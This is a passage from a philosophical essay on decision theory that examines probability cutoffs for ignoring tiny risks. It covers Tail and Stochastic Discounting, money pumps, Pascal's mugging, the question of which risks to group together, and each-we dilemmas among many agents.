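| A with 0.03 removed from each end | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| B with 0.03 removed from each end | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |

Both options are now worth 0.48/0.94 × $10, or about $5.11. Because they tie, the chooser compares their full expected values, which are $6 for A and $6.90 for B, and picks B. She would make the same choice whether the prizes depended on one set of four states, two coins or a random number, because the calculation uses only the prizes and their probabilities.

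Tail Discounting respects stochastic dominance, at least when the chooser faces a single choice. If one prospect gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching each level of value, its Q(u) is never lower, so its trimmed mean is never lower either. If the trimmed means tie, the full expected values break the tie in favour of the better prospect, provided they are finite.

### Counting value in layers

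Stochastic Discounting is a close relative that Kosonen sets out alongside it. It builds up the value of a prospect's gains in layers. Start with the smallest possible gain, multiplied by the chance of gaining at least that much. Add the step up to the next gain, multiplied by the chance of reaching it, and so on. Stop when the chance of reaching the next step falls below the cutoff:

value of gains = v₁ × P(at least v₁) + (v₂ − v₁) × P(at least v₂) + …

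The chooser treats losses the same way and adds the two totals. In the 0.03 case, both A and B give a 0.51 chance of at least $10, which is worth $5.10. The chance of reaching $100 is 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B, so the chooser stops before that step. The options tie, and B again wins on full expected value.

Tail Discounting deletes the chance of $100, while Stochastic Discounting treats it as a chance of $10. If the man's 1 in 100 risk of death is the only risk he faces, Stochastic Discounting counts all of it, while Tail Discounting counts only the 0.99% that lies outside the tail. Under Stochastic Discounting, then, a loss with a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 counts in full, but one with a chance just below that doesn't count at all, so a chooser may pay a substantial sum for an arbitrarily small reduction in probability. Kosonen regards this as a real but bearable drawback, because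 the chooser at least gets something for the money.

### Hiding a loss behind an unlikely event

Both rules violate Independence, the axiom that a preference between two prospects survives when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Kosonen's example uses a prospect that gives nothing, a 50-50 gamble between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000, and a sure $1. Obviously the chooser prefers nothing to the gamble. Now mix each of them with the sure $1, so that she has a 2% chance of facing it and a 98% chance of getting the dollar:

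| | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mix (2% chance of nothing) | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Risky mix (2% chance of the gamble) | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

Under Tail Discounting with a cutoff of 0.01, the chooser deletes the million-dollar loss from the risky mix. Every remaining outcome pays $1, so the mix is worth $1. She deletes only half of the 2% chance of nothing from the safe mix, which leaves the safe mix worth 0.97/0.98, or about 99 cents, so she prefers the risky mix. She also prefers it under Stochastic Discounting with a cutoff of 0.02, where the risky mix is worth 99 cents and the safe mix 98 cents.

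She would still accept the gamble for an extra cent or so however large the loss, even if it were a billion dollars or her life. The gamble could also be much worse than 50-50. Suppose the chance of facing it is 1.01%, and she then loses with a probability of about 99%. The overall chance of the loss is 1%, which fits inside the tail. The 1.01% chance of nothing extends slightly beyond it, so under Tail Discounting she still prefers the risky mix, although anyone who reaches the gamble will almost certainly lose.

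This is another way to split a risk. Making the loss depend on an unlikely event lowers its probability until it fits in the part of the ranking that she ignores, whereas redescribing the loss would have no effect.

### Paying for something she could have kept

A trader can exploit this. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with money pumps, in which someone who violates the axiom makes a series of trades that leave them worse off for certain. The familiar kind uses circular preferences, like those that Pairwise State Discounting produces.

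Kosonen's pump against discounting has a different structure. Suppose the chooser uses Tail Discounting and holds the risky mix. Before anyone knows whether she will face the gamble, the trader offers to swap her mix for the same mix with every payoff reduced by half a cent. If she refuses and then faces the gamble, the trader will offer to exchange it for nothing.

She reasons backwards. If she reached the gamble, she would take the exchange, because getting nothing is better than an even chance of losing a million dollars. So refusing the first offer would leave her with the safe mix, which she values at 99 cents. Accepting would leave her with the risky mix minus half a cent, which she values at 99.5 cents. She therefore accepts, paying half a cent to give up her chance of escaping the gamble. But she could have kept the risky mix for free by refusing both offers, which would have left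 her half a cent better off in every state.

A defender might object that the better plan was never really available, since the agent knows she wouldn't carry it out. Kosonen replies that this is no defence, because the agent's preferences are what stopped her, and the pump is an argument against those preferences.

Another defence is resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan and sticking to it unless something unexpected happens. A resolute chooser refuses the first offer and, if she then faces the gamble, also refuses the exchange. The trader gets nothing, but she keeps a gamble with an even chance of losing a million dollars and only a dollar to win, even though she could walk away. Resolute choosers accept that a plan can justify a choice that would look odd by itself, so people who violate Independence for other reasons may be able to use resolute choice against money pumps.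 Kosonen thinks this particular choice is too bad for any plan to justify, which is hard to deny in the 99% version.

The problem arises even without resolute choice or the trader. If the chooser could decide whether to keep the gamble before learning whether she would face it, she would commit to keeping it. Kosonen concedes that some will call this objection circular, since committing to the gamble in advance is just choosing the risky mix. That is a fair reply to the claim that her commitment is a further mistake, but it doesn't make the risky mix itself look better.

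Kosonen considers other ways out. The chooser could ignore her own future choices. She would then refuse the first offer, thinking she was keeping the risky mix. But a trader who starts her with the safe mix can sell her the risky one for half a cent and, if she faces the gamble, take the gamble back and give her nothing in return. She ends up with the safe mix minus half a cent. She could instead adopt a rule against any plan that costs more than an otherwise identical one. That rule stops her paying the half cent but leaves her with the safe mix, which she thinks is worse than the offer she refused. The trader can also get round the rule by changing the odds of the mix very slightly, so that the two plans are no longer otherwise identical.

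This money pump contains no series of similar choices, so defenders of cutoffs can't answer it as they have answered some objections about repeated gambles, by saying that a chooser should judge similar choices together. Their one good reply is that, as Kosonen notes, people who put no upper limit on value are vulnerable to money pumps even without a cutoff, because they violate versions of Independence that apply to infinitely many prospects. Still, the trader in this example needs only two offers and ordinary sums of money.

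### When something just as bad might happen anyway

Tail Discounting removes a fixed amount of probability, so whether a new risk fits in the tail depends on what is already there. Suppose the man is deciding whether to open one canister for a penny, and there is also some chance that he will die in a way just as bad from another cause. The canister adds 1 in 20,000 to his risk, and the cutoff is 1 in 10,000. If he ranks final outcomes, this much of the added risk counts:

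| Chance of an equally bad death from another cause | Share of the canister's risk that counts |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 1 in 15,000 | One third |
| 1 in 10,190 (Buffon's 56-year-old, in one day) | About 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | All of it |

In the bottom row, he faces a 0.1% chance of death without the canister and a 0.105% chance with it. Removing the worst 0.01% leaves 0.09% and 0.095%, so all of the added risk remains. This doesn't require the two deaths to be equally bad. If the canister would kill him today and an illness might kill him tomorrow, the canister deaths rank as worse and fall in the ignored tail, but an equal probability of illness deaths then moves out of the tail and counts.

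Oddly, under this rule a man in perfect safety may open the canister, but a man already in danger must leave it shut, even though the canister does the same thing to both. And since everyone runs some risk of dying, the cutoff may do little to discount ordinary fatal dangers. If Buffon's man, who has a 3.5% chance of dying within a year, ranks his possible lives rather than just today's outcomes, almost any added risk of early death will count nearly in full.

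The same thing happens with good outcomes. If someone thinks they have a non-negligible chance of going to Heaven, and that Heaven would be at least as good as a thousand quadrillion happy days, then the mugger's promise of that many days isn't extreme enough to be ignored. Tail Discounting gives it full weight, however improbable it is. Tail Discounting also gives full weight to improbable outcomes that aren't extreme. Kosonen argues that it wouldn't ignore near-term human extinction even if extinction were very improbable. There is a non-negligible chance that the future will be worse than extinction, for example because of human and animal suffering, and a non-negligible chance that it will be better, so extinction would fall in the middle of the ranking. That may be the right conclusion about extinction, but it isn't what someone who adopted a cutoff to ignore improbable outcomes wanted.

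Chances the chooser cannot influence, and facts about the distant past, can matter in the same way. If Stochastic Discounting is applied to final outcomes, learning that past centuries were happier than we thought could oblige us to take a tiny chance of disaster seriously, because the world's total value would now be positive even if the disaster happened. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under timid theories in general, events far away in space and time can affect which action is best.

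The alternative is to rank changes instead of final outcomes. The chooser compares each option with a baseline in which they do nothing, works out how much better or worse it is in each state, and applies the cutoff to the largest gains and losses. Kosonen gives an example in which the two versions of Stochastic Discounting disagree. The cutoff is 0.02, and the choice is between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.99 chance of winning $10. Someone with no money takes the gamble on either version. Someone with $2,000 also takes it if they rank changes, since the loss is too improbable to count. But if they rank final wealth, the gamble gives them at least $1,000 for certain and a 0.99 chance of $2,010, so the possible loss lowers its value to $1,999.90. They refuse it, because the sure dollar would leave them with $2,001.

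If we rank changes, then in the case of the man with the canister, none of the added risk counts in any row of the table. Pascal can also keep his money, whatever he believes about Heaven. This is much closer to what people wanted from a cutoff.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Ranking changes from a baseline, though, leads to preferences for plainly worse prospects. Suppose a machine will pick a whole number from 1 to 20,000, each equally likely, and a woman holds a ticket that pays that number in dollars. For 50 cents, a trader will swap it for a ticket that pays a dollar more on every number except 20,000, on which it pays $1. Both tickets have the same chance of paying each amount from $1 to $20,000, so she would be paying 50 cents for nothing. But with the old ticket as her baseline, the swap leaves her 50 cents better off on 19,999 numbers and $19,999.50 worse off on one. The 1 in 20,000 chance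 of that loss is below the cutoff, so she ignores it and pays for the swap.

The trader now offers another ticket, which again pays a dollar more on every number except the one on which her current ticket pays $20,000. If she treats whichever ticket she holds as the baseline, she accepts this offer and each one after it. After 20,000 swaps, she holds her original ticket again and has paid $10,000. If she keeps the original ticket as her baseline, she stops after two swaps, but has still paid a dollar for a ticket with the same prospects as the original.

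Ranking final outcomes prevents all this, since every ticket then has the same trimmed mean. It also can't produce a circle, because it scores every prospect on one scale and breaks ties on another. But it brings back the verdict about the mugger. Suppose the chooser already has a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of some enormous good. However small an increase in that chance she is offered, she will give up a sure benefit for it if the good is large enough, just as an expected-value maximiser would.

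In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (named after Nicolaus Bernoulli), Cibinel (2023) considers lotteries like Pruss's, in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored. Because of such lotteries, anyone who wants a cutoff needs a procedure for telling the small chances that count from those that don't. Cibinel argues that every such procedure leads either to circular preferences, as in the ticket example, or to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected value with unlimited payoffs, as in the example of the chooser with a background chance of an enormous good. Procedures not covered by these examples may reach the same results by different routes.

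Letting the cutoff vary does not seem to solve the problem. Kosonen reports that N. J. J. Smith (not the Smith of the asbestos example) sets no universal cutoff and suggests that it might not apply at all to prospects with finitely many outcomes. But the mugger's offer has finitely many outcomes, so exempting such prospects would mean paying him. Cibinel argues that varying the cutoff with the context does not avoid the dilemma either. If a chooser lowers the cutoff whenever it would remove too much, tiny chances count again. If she sets a new cutoff for each pair of options, she judges different pairs by different standards.

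Cibinel's argument concerns precise procedures, but making the cutoff vague wouldn't solve the problem with the tickets. If the cutoff lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the trader can use a machine with ten million numbers, and the chance of the bad number will be clearly below that range. Vagueness would, however, weaken the complaint that a tiny difference in probability shouldn't matter so much.

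There is a theoretical reason to expect a choice like this. Kosonen cites a result by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson that any theory that rejects fanaticism must violate either stochastic dominance or Separability, the principle that what happens in places one cannot affect should not change how one's own options rank. Stochastic Discounting violates Separability if it ranks final outcomes and stochastic dominance if it ranks changes. Cibinel argues that unless someone finds a general framework that vindicates discounting, we have to accept the costs of fanaticism or question whether a normative theory of decision is possible. In a paper on money pumps published a year later, Kosonen bases the case against discounting on Independence instead, and argues that much of the discussion applies to other theories that violate that axiom.

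### One canister at a time

Neither way of ranking outcomes stops a chooser from dividing a risk into separate acts. Suppose the man faces no other danger and opens the 200 canisters one by one, for a penny each. The first opening's 1 in 20,000 chance of death lies within the bottom 1 in 10,000 of his ranking, so he ignores it and opens the canister. If he survives, he ranks the outcomes again, and the next canister's risk falls within the new tail. He continues, as he did under the simple rule, until about half the canisters in the store are open.

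Suppose that, before opening any, he ranks the outcomes of opening all 200. The risk of death is 1 in 100, and ignoring 1 in 10,000 leaves 99% of that risk, so he refuses. If he can choose in advance how many to open, he opens two, because their combined risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 and falls entirely within the ignored tail. Opening a third would leave a 1 in 20,000 chance of death outside the tail, and a penny doesn't compensate for that.

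A background risk can change this, but only by accident. If illness already gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally bad death and he ranks final outcomes, the risk from each canister counts in full and he won't open even the first. If he ranks changes instead, he opens them one by one, however ill he is.

So the same man, with the same cutoff and canisters, opens two or ten thousand depending on whether he ranks the outcomes of a whole plan or of the next opening. Tail Discounting specifies how to evaluate a prospect, but not how many of his acts the prospect should include.

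## Should the cutoff apply to a lifetime or a whole policy?

A cutoff can't be applied to a continuing risk until someone specifies a period. Buffon used a single day, so his small figure becomes a large one over a year or a decade. Many cutoffs don't specify a period. For example, the glossary entry *risk de minimis* from IUPAC, the chemists' standards body, gives the usual figure as a probability below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, with no period. According to a University of Delaware teaching slide, *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, US agencies often use 1 in a million over a 70-year lifetime. That is about 1 in 26 billion a day, so a daily cutoff of 1 in a million is more than 25,000 times as permissive as a lifetime one.

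The table shows how much risk a person can ignore over 70 years if the risk in each period is just under the cutoff and they consider each period separately.

| Period compared with the cutoff | Total ignored, cutoff 1 in 10,000 | Total ignored, cutoff 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 92% | 2.5% |
| Month | 8% | 0.08% |
| Year | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| Lifetime | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The same thing happens with risks to whole societies. Suppose a policy carries a one in six risk of catastrophe per century, at a constant rate. That is about 1 in 550 a year, or 1 in 200,000 a day. A government that renews the policy yearly can't ignore the risk under any cutoff mentioned so far, but one that renews it daily and considers only the coming day can ignore it under Buffon's cutoff and under IUPAC's higher figure.

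We could instead treat the cutoff as a rate, such as 1 in 10,000 per day. Halving the period halves the risk but leaves the rate the same, so nobody could get under the cutoff by dividing a risk into shorter periods. But a rate gives strange results for very brief and very long exposures. Swallowing a mushroom that has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing you takes about a second, which works out at 1 in 1,200 per day, well over the cutoff. Living for ten years next to a hazard slightly under the cutoff has about a 30% chance of killing you, yet under this rule we would ignore it.

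The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), doubted that Buffon's figure reflected a judgement. He agreed that people disregard the chance of dying within a day, but put this down to "thoughtlessness" rather than "reflection". He asked whether we would be perfectly easy if a public lottery were about to choose an immediate victim and our name were on one of the ten thousand tickets. If Gibbon is right, people's calm about a single day is no reason to make a day the unit, and many of the same people buy life insurance by the year or the decade.

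### Isaacs's argument from repetition

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs uses repetition to argue against cutoffs in general in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (*Mind*, 2016). Someone who neglects small enough probabilities will accept a tiny chance of disaster in return for a small benefit. If the offer is repeated, they have the same reason to accept each time, and they go on accepting until disaster is almost certain. For example, suppose a woman with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 is repeatedly offered a penny to run an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of death. If she accepts 100,000 offers, she has a 99.3% chance of dying, and she earns $1,000 if she lives.

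This is awkward for defenders of cutoffs, who wanted to avoid a similar outcome. Monton objects in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and very probably end up poor and close to death. The woman who takes the pennies also needlessly and very probably ends up dead, because she uses a cutoff.

A very low cutoff makes the argument harmless in practice, at least for one person. At Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, someone who ran a risk just under the cutoff every second for 70 years would ignore a total risk of only about 1 in 900,000. But a cutoff that low doesn't cover the everyday risks that people wanted a cutoff to let them ignore. The cook who drives to the shops without thinking about killing a pedestrian is ignoring a risk far larger than 1 in 2 quadrillion.

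### Two acts that are each permissible

Moral absolutists, who think some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, face a version of the problem that arises with only two acts. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill several people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. An absolutist thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but permissible to kill someone who is trying to commit murder. The absolutist isn't sure whether this skier knows what he is doing, so needs a rule for how probable the skier's innocence must be for shooting him to be wrong.

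Suppose the rule allows shooting when the probability of innocence is below 5%. Two skiers on two slopes each threaten a different group of people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule allows the absolutist to shoot each skier if the shootings are judged separately. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule prohibits shooting both if that counts as a single act.

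Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). They argue that moral constraints of this kind protect individuals, so the absolutist should consider the risk of wronging each person separately. Neither skier can complain about the combined 7.8% risk, because neither has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed. On this view, shooting both is permissible.

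This seems a reasonable thing for an absolutist to say about two skiers, but it doesn't help with the man in the room full of canisters. All 200 openings endanger the same man, so anyone concerned with what each person could complain about should look at the whole series of acts and add up the 200 risks to him.

Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) generalizes the difficulty. If a theory gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others, it needs a rule for cases where such a reason only might apply. If the theory ignores the reason unless it is certain to apply, the theory hardly ever matters, because almost nothing is certain. If any chance at all is enough, the theory is absurdly demanding. A threshold in between produces pairs of acts like the two shootings.

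### Judging similar choices together

The most popular repair is whole-policy evaluation, which compares the cutoff with the total risk of a series of acts. N. J. J. Smith replied to Isaacs along these lines in *Mind* in 2016, and Monton similarly holds that a chooser should judge relevantly similar choices together. The woman offered pennies should ask whether to adopt a policy of accepting, and that policy has a 99.3% chance of killing her.

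An argument usually made on the other side gives a good reason for this. People often defend maximising expected value by saying it is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy in the long run, since average results tend to come close to the expected value. Kosonen points out that this depends on which gambles the long run contains. In a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell", Satan offers to flip a coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million offers is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because he maximises expected utility, and so commits humanity to a billion years of torture that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

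Here, refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy. If "overwhelmingly likely" means a probability above 99.99%, then by the same principle the woman should not take the pennies, although each penny taken alone is 99.995% likely to leave her better off. The deciding factor is whether the unlikely event is likely to happen at some point in the series, so defenders of cutoffs have a principled reason to look at the whole series.

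Looking at the whole series of choices also weakens the case for having a cutoff. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we think about the larger series a moral decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. If that is right, a defender of the cutoff who groups choices widely will agree with expected value maximization about nearly everything that comes up often. The cutoff will matter only for chances that remain tiny over a whole lifetime, as in Pascal's mugging. Some defenders may be happy with that, because the mugging was their main worry.

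### Which choices are similar?

Suppose the man with the canisters counts only canister openings as similar. Opening two uses up his allowance of 1 in 10,000, but he can still climb a rotten ladder, then swim in a river with a strong current, then eat a mushroom that might be poisonous. If he does 200 different kinds of dangerous act once each, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing him, he ignores a total risk of about 1 in 100. He could also argue that opening a red canister isn't similar to opening a blue one. This is the problem of individuating outcomes again, now applied to kinds of act.

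The obvious alternative is to count every act that risks the same harm. But everyday life includes so many such acts that their total risk exceeds any cutoff people have found useful. Suppose an absolutist thinks no amount of convenience could justify killing someone, and she makes one car trip a day for 50 years. If each trip has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian, the total risk is about 0.18%, or 18 times a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. The cutoff would allow her only about 1,000 trips in her life, a limit she would reach in a little under three years. After that, she could not drive to the pharmacy to fetch a friend's painkillers, which is the kind of trip the cutoff was supposed to allow. Evaluating the whole policy avoids Jackson and Smith's problem but makes her theory absurdly demanding, as Huemer's argument would lead us to expect.

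If risks are grouped widely, the mugger's offer can also end up above the cutoff. Suppose a woman gives money every year to projects that each have a small chance of saving an enormous number of lives, and the total chance that at least one succeeds is 1 in 5,000. If she counts the mugger's offer as another small chance of doing enormous good, it joins a group whose total probability is above the cutoff. A rule that ignores or counts whole groups would then require her to count his offer too, and to pay him if he promises enough. She can avoid this by putting his offer in a different group, but she needs a reason other than wanting to keep her money.

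There may be a sensible middle ground, since most people would readily group the canister openings together and leave out the mushroom. But these judgements probably follow practical features, such as whether the same person keeps making the same offer, and it's hard to see why those features should determine how much a chance of death matters.

### How long is the series?

Even when the kind of act is clear, the cutoff must cover a specified period. If the man allows himself a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per calendar year, he can open two canisters on 31 December and two more on 1 January, running a risk of 1 in 5,000 within two days. He can close this loophole by applying the allowance to any 365 consecutive days. But he can still open 140 canisters in 70 years, and their risks add up to 0.7%.

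A lifetime is the least arbitrary period for a person, since a person can die only once and faces no risk after that. But it has the odd effect of giving a man of 90 the same allowance for his few remaining years as a man of 20 has for 70 years. The older man can therefore take much larger risks each year. Perhaps that is right, because he has less to lose.

Governments, companies and families have no natural lifespan, and over an unlimited period any constant risk eventually exceeds the cutoff. A danger with a one in a billion chance of happening each year has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening within 100,000 years. An institution that plans for an unlimited future therefore can't ignore any constant risk, and one that counts only the risk over the next 50 years needs a reason for choosing that period.

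### Does a risk already survived use up the allowance?

Suppose the man allows himself a total lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, has opened two canisters, and is still alive. Whether he may open a third depends on whether the two he survived still count toward that total, and there are problems both with counting them and with leaving them out.

If they don't count, the allowance hardly restrains him. Each new canister fits within it, so he opens about half the store, just as he did when he considered each act separately. Planning ahead doesn't help if he makes a new plan every time he survives.

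If they do count, what he should do depends on events that no longer make a difference to him. Imagine twins, one of whom opened two canisters yesterday and survived unharmed. Each is now offered a penny to open a canister from identical stores of 20,000. Their futures are the same in every respect, yet one may accept and the other must refuse. If the first twin has forgotten whether he opened any, he has to find out, even though the answer would not change his chance of dying today.

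Someone could defend counting past risks as a case of resolute choice. The man planned to open two canisters and is keeping to his plan, without pretending that the earlier openings are still dangerous. This defense works best when he knows from the outset what offers will come. If the crates arrive without warning, years apart, he never planned the series. He can say that he is following the plan he would have made at birth if he had known about the crates. That may be the best answer available, but it requires him to give up something today because of a plan he never made.

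Expected value reasoning avoids the question because it gives every risk some weight, however small. The man counts a risk when he decides whether to run it and drops it once he has survived. He can have reason to stop before he has used up the allowance.

### Why should the last act be different?

Anyone who applies the cutoff to a whole policy must also explain why one of many identical acts is wrong. Suppose a man's total risk would stay just under his cutoff if he opened 199 canisters and would exceed it if he opened a 200th. The 200th canister came from the same crate and is about as likely to kill him as any other. If he had opened it first, that would have been permissible, and opening some other canister would have been wrong instead.

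The effect is clearest with prices. Suppose each canister carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, and the man wants $1,000 to take that risk when he counts it. His rule ignores any total up to 1 in 10,000 but counts any larger total in full. He will open the first two canisters for a penny each. The third raises the risk he counts from zero to 3 in 20,000, so he wants $3,000 to open it, of which $2,000 is for the risks he has already survived. He wants $1,000 for the fourth.

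Tail Discounting does better here. It ignores a probability of 1 in 10,000 however large the total is, so applied to the whole series it gives prices of a penny, a penny, $1,000 and $1,000. But he still treats the second and third openings differently, although they are equally dangerous. Rethink Priorities lists this kind of jump among the standard objections to rounding down, because the principles of rational behaviour change abruptly at some probability for no apparent reason.

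One answer is that the cutoff is vague. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses at length the work of the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asked why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is larger by a thousandth of a percent. Peterson concluded that there is no exact limit, though some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't. So no particular canister opening makes the series wrong. Opening one is fine, opening 200 isn't, and some numbers in between are unclear. People accept this kind of vagueness about heaps of sand, and it is a fair reply to the complaint about the last act. But the man has to stop somewhere, and this answer doesn't help him decide when.

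Another answer is that the allowance is a budget. The last act is wrong because earlier acts have used up the allowance, even if they were identical to it. This seems right, but it changes what a cutoff is. If the man may open only two canisters in his life, he shouldn't open one for a penny today when someone may offer him $500 tomorrow. He should therefore give some weight to every small risk, including the first, although a cutoff was supposed to give such risks no weight at all.

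### A pointless risk just under the cutoff

Even if everyone agreed which acts belong to a series and how long it lasts, the dominance problem would still arise, because a rule that ignores a small total risk treats taking that risk the same as not taking it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson give an example with a single choice, in which a risk analyst has to rank types of paint for a playground by health risk alone. Two paints are the same except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child uses the playground is below the cutoff, the rule ranks the paints as equal, just as it ranked a free lottery ticket equal to nothing. They use the example to show that such cases aren't far-fetched. They also argue that a strict cutoff lets people skip safety measures that cost nothing.

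Applying the cutoff to a whole policy can still permit a pointless risk to children. For example, a council might be choosing a paint for all its playgrounds for the next 30 years, where the total chance that the risky paint gives any child cancer is 1 in 11,000. That is just under a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, so the cutoff allows the council to be indifferent between the risky paint and the alternative.

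A tiebreaker would make the council choose the safe paint, as Lexical Discounting does in simple cases. But if the risky paint were a cent cheaper over the 30 years, the council would buy it, because there would be no tie to break. The council would also be unwilling to pay a cent for insurance covering a child's treatment, because it has given the child's illness no weight. Barrington notes that people who exclude an improbable state won't take any bet on it, since they have in effect assigned it a probability of zero.

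Evaluating the whole policy does limit the damage. A council that considers each tin of paint separately could give many children cancer, while one that considers the whole policy accepts a pointless risk of at most 1 in 10,000. A lower cutoff makes this risk smaller. Someone who treats the cutoff as a rough tool could reasonably accept this flaw, but it's a problem for anyone who thinks the cutoff is part of what makes a choice rational.

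### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Lundgren and Stefánsson think cutoffs fail because of the choice between small and large units. They first argue that no single cutoff could work in every context. Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a world population of 10²⁰, where such a risk to each person would mean about 100 million expected deaths. Whether a risk is negligible therefore depends on the context, including how many people face it, and someone has to decide how large the context is.

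Suppose a risk of 1 in 100,000 per person is negligible when at most 1,000 people face it. A substance exposes everyone in a country of a million people to this risk, and the country is divided into 1,000 towns of 1,000. Each town council finds the risk negligible. Across the whole country, the expected number of deaths is ten, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is over 99.99%.

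Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that both ways of applying the cutoff fail. Applying it locally leads people to treat an almost certain death as negligible, but the cutoff was meant to let them ignore things that would almost certainly make no difference. Applying it globally requires considering the whole population over time. A regulator assessing a new chemical would need to know about its long-run effects and about other chemicals approved later. Ordinary people and institutions can't work this out, and perhaps even ideally rational ones couldn't, since the future may not be settled. If people may choose between local and global application, the principle gives contradictory advice.

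Cutoffs also lose their most modest defence, that they save effort, if using them properly requires surveying all of the chooser's risks. Lundgren and Stefánsson acknowledge that Adler called saving effort only a potential justification for some version of the principle. Setting the cutoff by expected harm instead of probability doesn't help either, because dividing a risk also reduces the expected harm of each part.

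Risk analysts Aven and Seif (2022) defend the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in ...". In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle in a risk analysis context*, they argue that the debate has relied too much on frameworks based on probability alone, and they bring in approaches that also look at uncertainty. One way to develop this is to let people ignore a risk only if its probability is low and they have strong evidence for that estimate.

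In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren respond to Aven and Seif and clarify their original argument. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) had already covered differences in evidence, writing that their problems arise at any level of uncertainty for which someone sets a cutoff. The canister case supports them. Everyone knows that exactly one of the 20,000 canisters is lethal, so the evidence for each probability could hardly be better, and the man can still open them one at a time. A knowledge test would usefully stop people from ignoring risks they understand badly, but they would still need a way to decide which risks to add together.

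Defenders can better answer the claim that global application is impossible by pointing out that a chooser can use a total without knowing the whole future. If the man expects to face about 1,000 risks like this one in his life, he can divide his lifetime allowance of 1 in 10,000 by 1,000 and ignore any single risk below 1 in 10 million. He needs only one rough estimate of how many such risks he will face. The result is still a cutoff for single acts, and it's easy to use.

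Dividing a total risk allowance equally among the expected risks works only if the number of risks is right, and people can change that number. Someone who expects 1,000 risks and meets 10,000 may ignore ten times as much risk as he intended. A regulator who allots each chemical a thousandth of the total has the same problem when manufacturers bring out more chemicals than expected, or sell one product as ten.

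## What if each piece of the risk belongs to a different agent?

Someone who divides a risk into many acts of his own can at least add up their risks. If each piece belongs to a different agent, nobody has a series of acts to judge. Parfit calls the resulting problem an each-we dilemma, in which, if each of us does better by a theory's standard, we together do worse by the same standard. Kosonen distinguishes it from a Prisoner's Dilemma, which arises among people who want different things. Impartial altruists who all accept the same moral theory can still face an each-we dilemma.

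### The asteroid nobody tries to stop

Kosonen's Asteroid case is easier to follow with figures. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 operators, each with a defence system that has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and that a launch costs $1,000. If they all launch, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%, at a total cost of $100 million. A single operator faces this choice:

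| | Every system fails | Only hers would succeed | Another system succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Collision, $1,000 spent | No collision, $1,000 spent | No collision, $1,000 spent |
| Do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

Launching is better only in the middle column. The probability of that column is 1 in 20,000 if nobody else launches and about 1 in 3 million if everybody else does, because another system will then almost certainly succeed. Both are below a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, so an operator who ignores states less probable than that ignores the middle column. She loses $1,000 by launching in the other two columns, so she should do nothing, whatever she expects the others to do. All 100,000 operators reason this way, so nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

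Without a cutoff, an operator would launch even if everyone else did, as long as preventing the collision was worth more than about $3 billion to her. People often defend voting in the same way. One vote will almost certainly not decide an election, but if it does, it affects millions of people. This defence fails if the chance of casting the deciding vote is below the cutoff.

Under one version of Tail Discounting, which ranks final outcomes, the result is less uniform because everyone may launch or nobody may, depending on what the operators expect of each other. If an operator expects nobody else to launch, her 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the Earth lies in the ignored tail, so she does nothing. If she expects everyone else to launch, the remaining chance of a collision is about 0.7%, well outside the tail, and even her 1 in 3 million reduction counts in full.

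### Two hundred strangers and one man

The same structure applies if the 200 strangers each open a canister outside the man's door at the same moment, for a penny each, and each ignores the small risk he adds. If 20,000 strangers opened the whole store of canisters this way, the man would certainly die for a total of $200, and none of the strangers would have broken the rule.

One repair for absolutist theories was to add up the risks to each person who could complain. Here the man can complain about a total risk of 1 in 100, but he has nobody to complain to, because each stranger added only 1 in 20,000.

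Judging a whole policy doesn't help the strangers the way it might help one person who repeats a choice. Kosonen notes that Monton and N. J. J. Smith assume a rational agent can commit to future choices, but no stranger can commit the other 199 to a choice.

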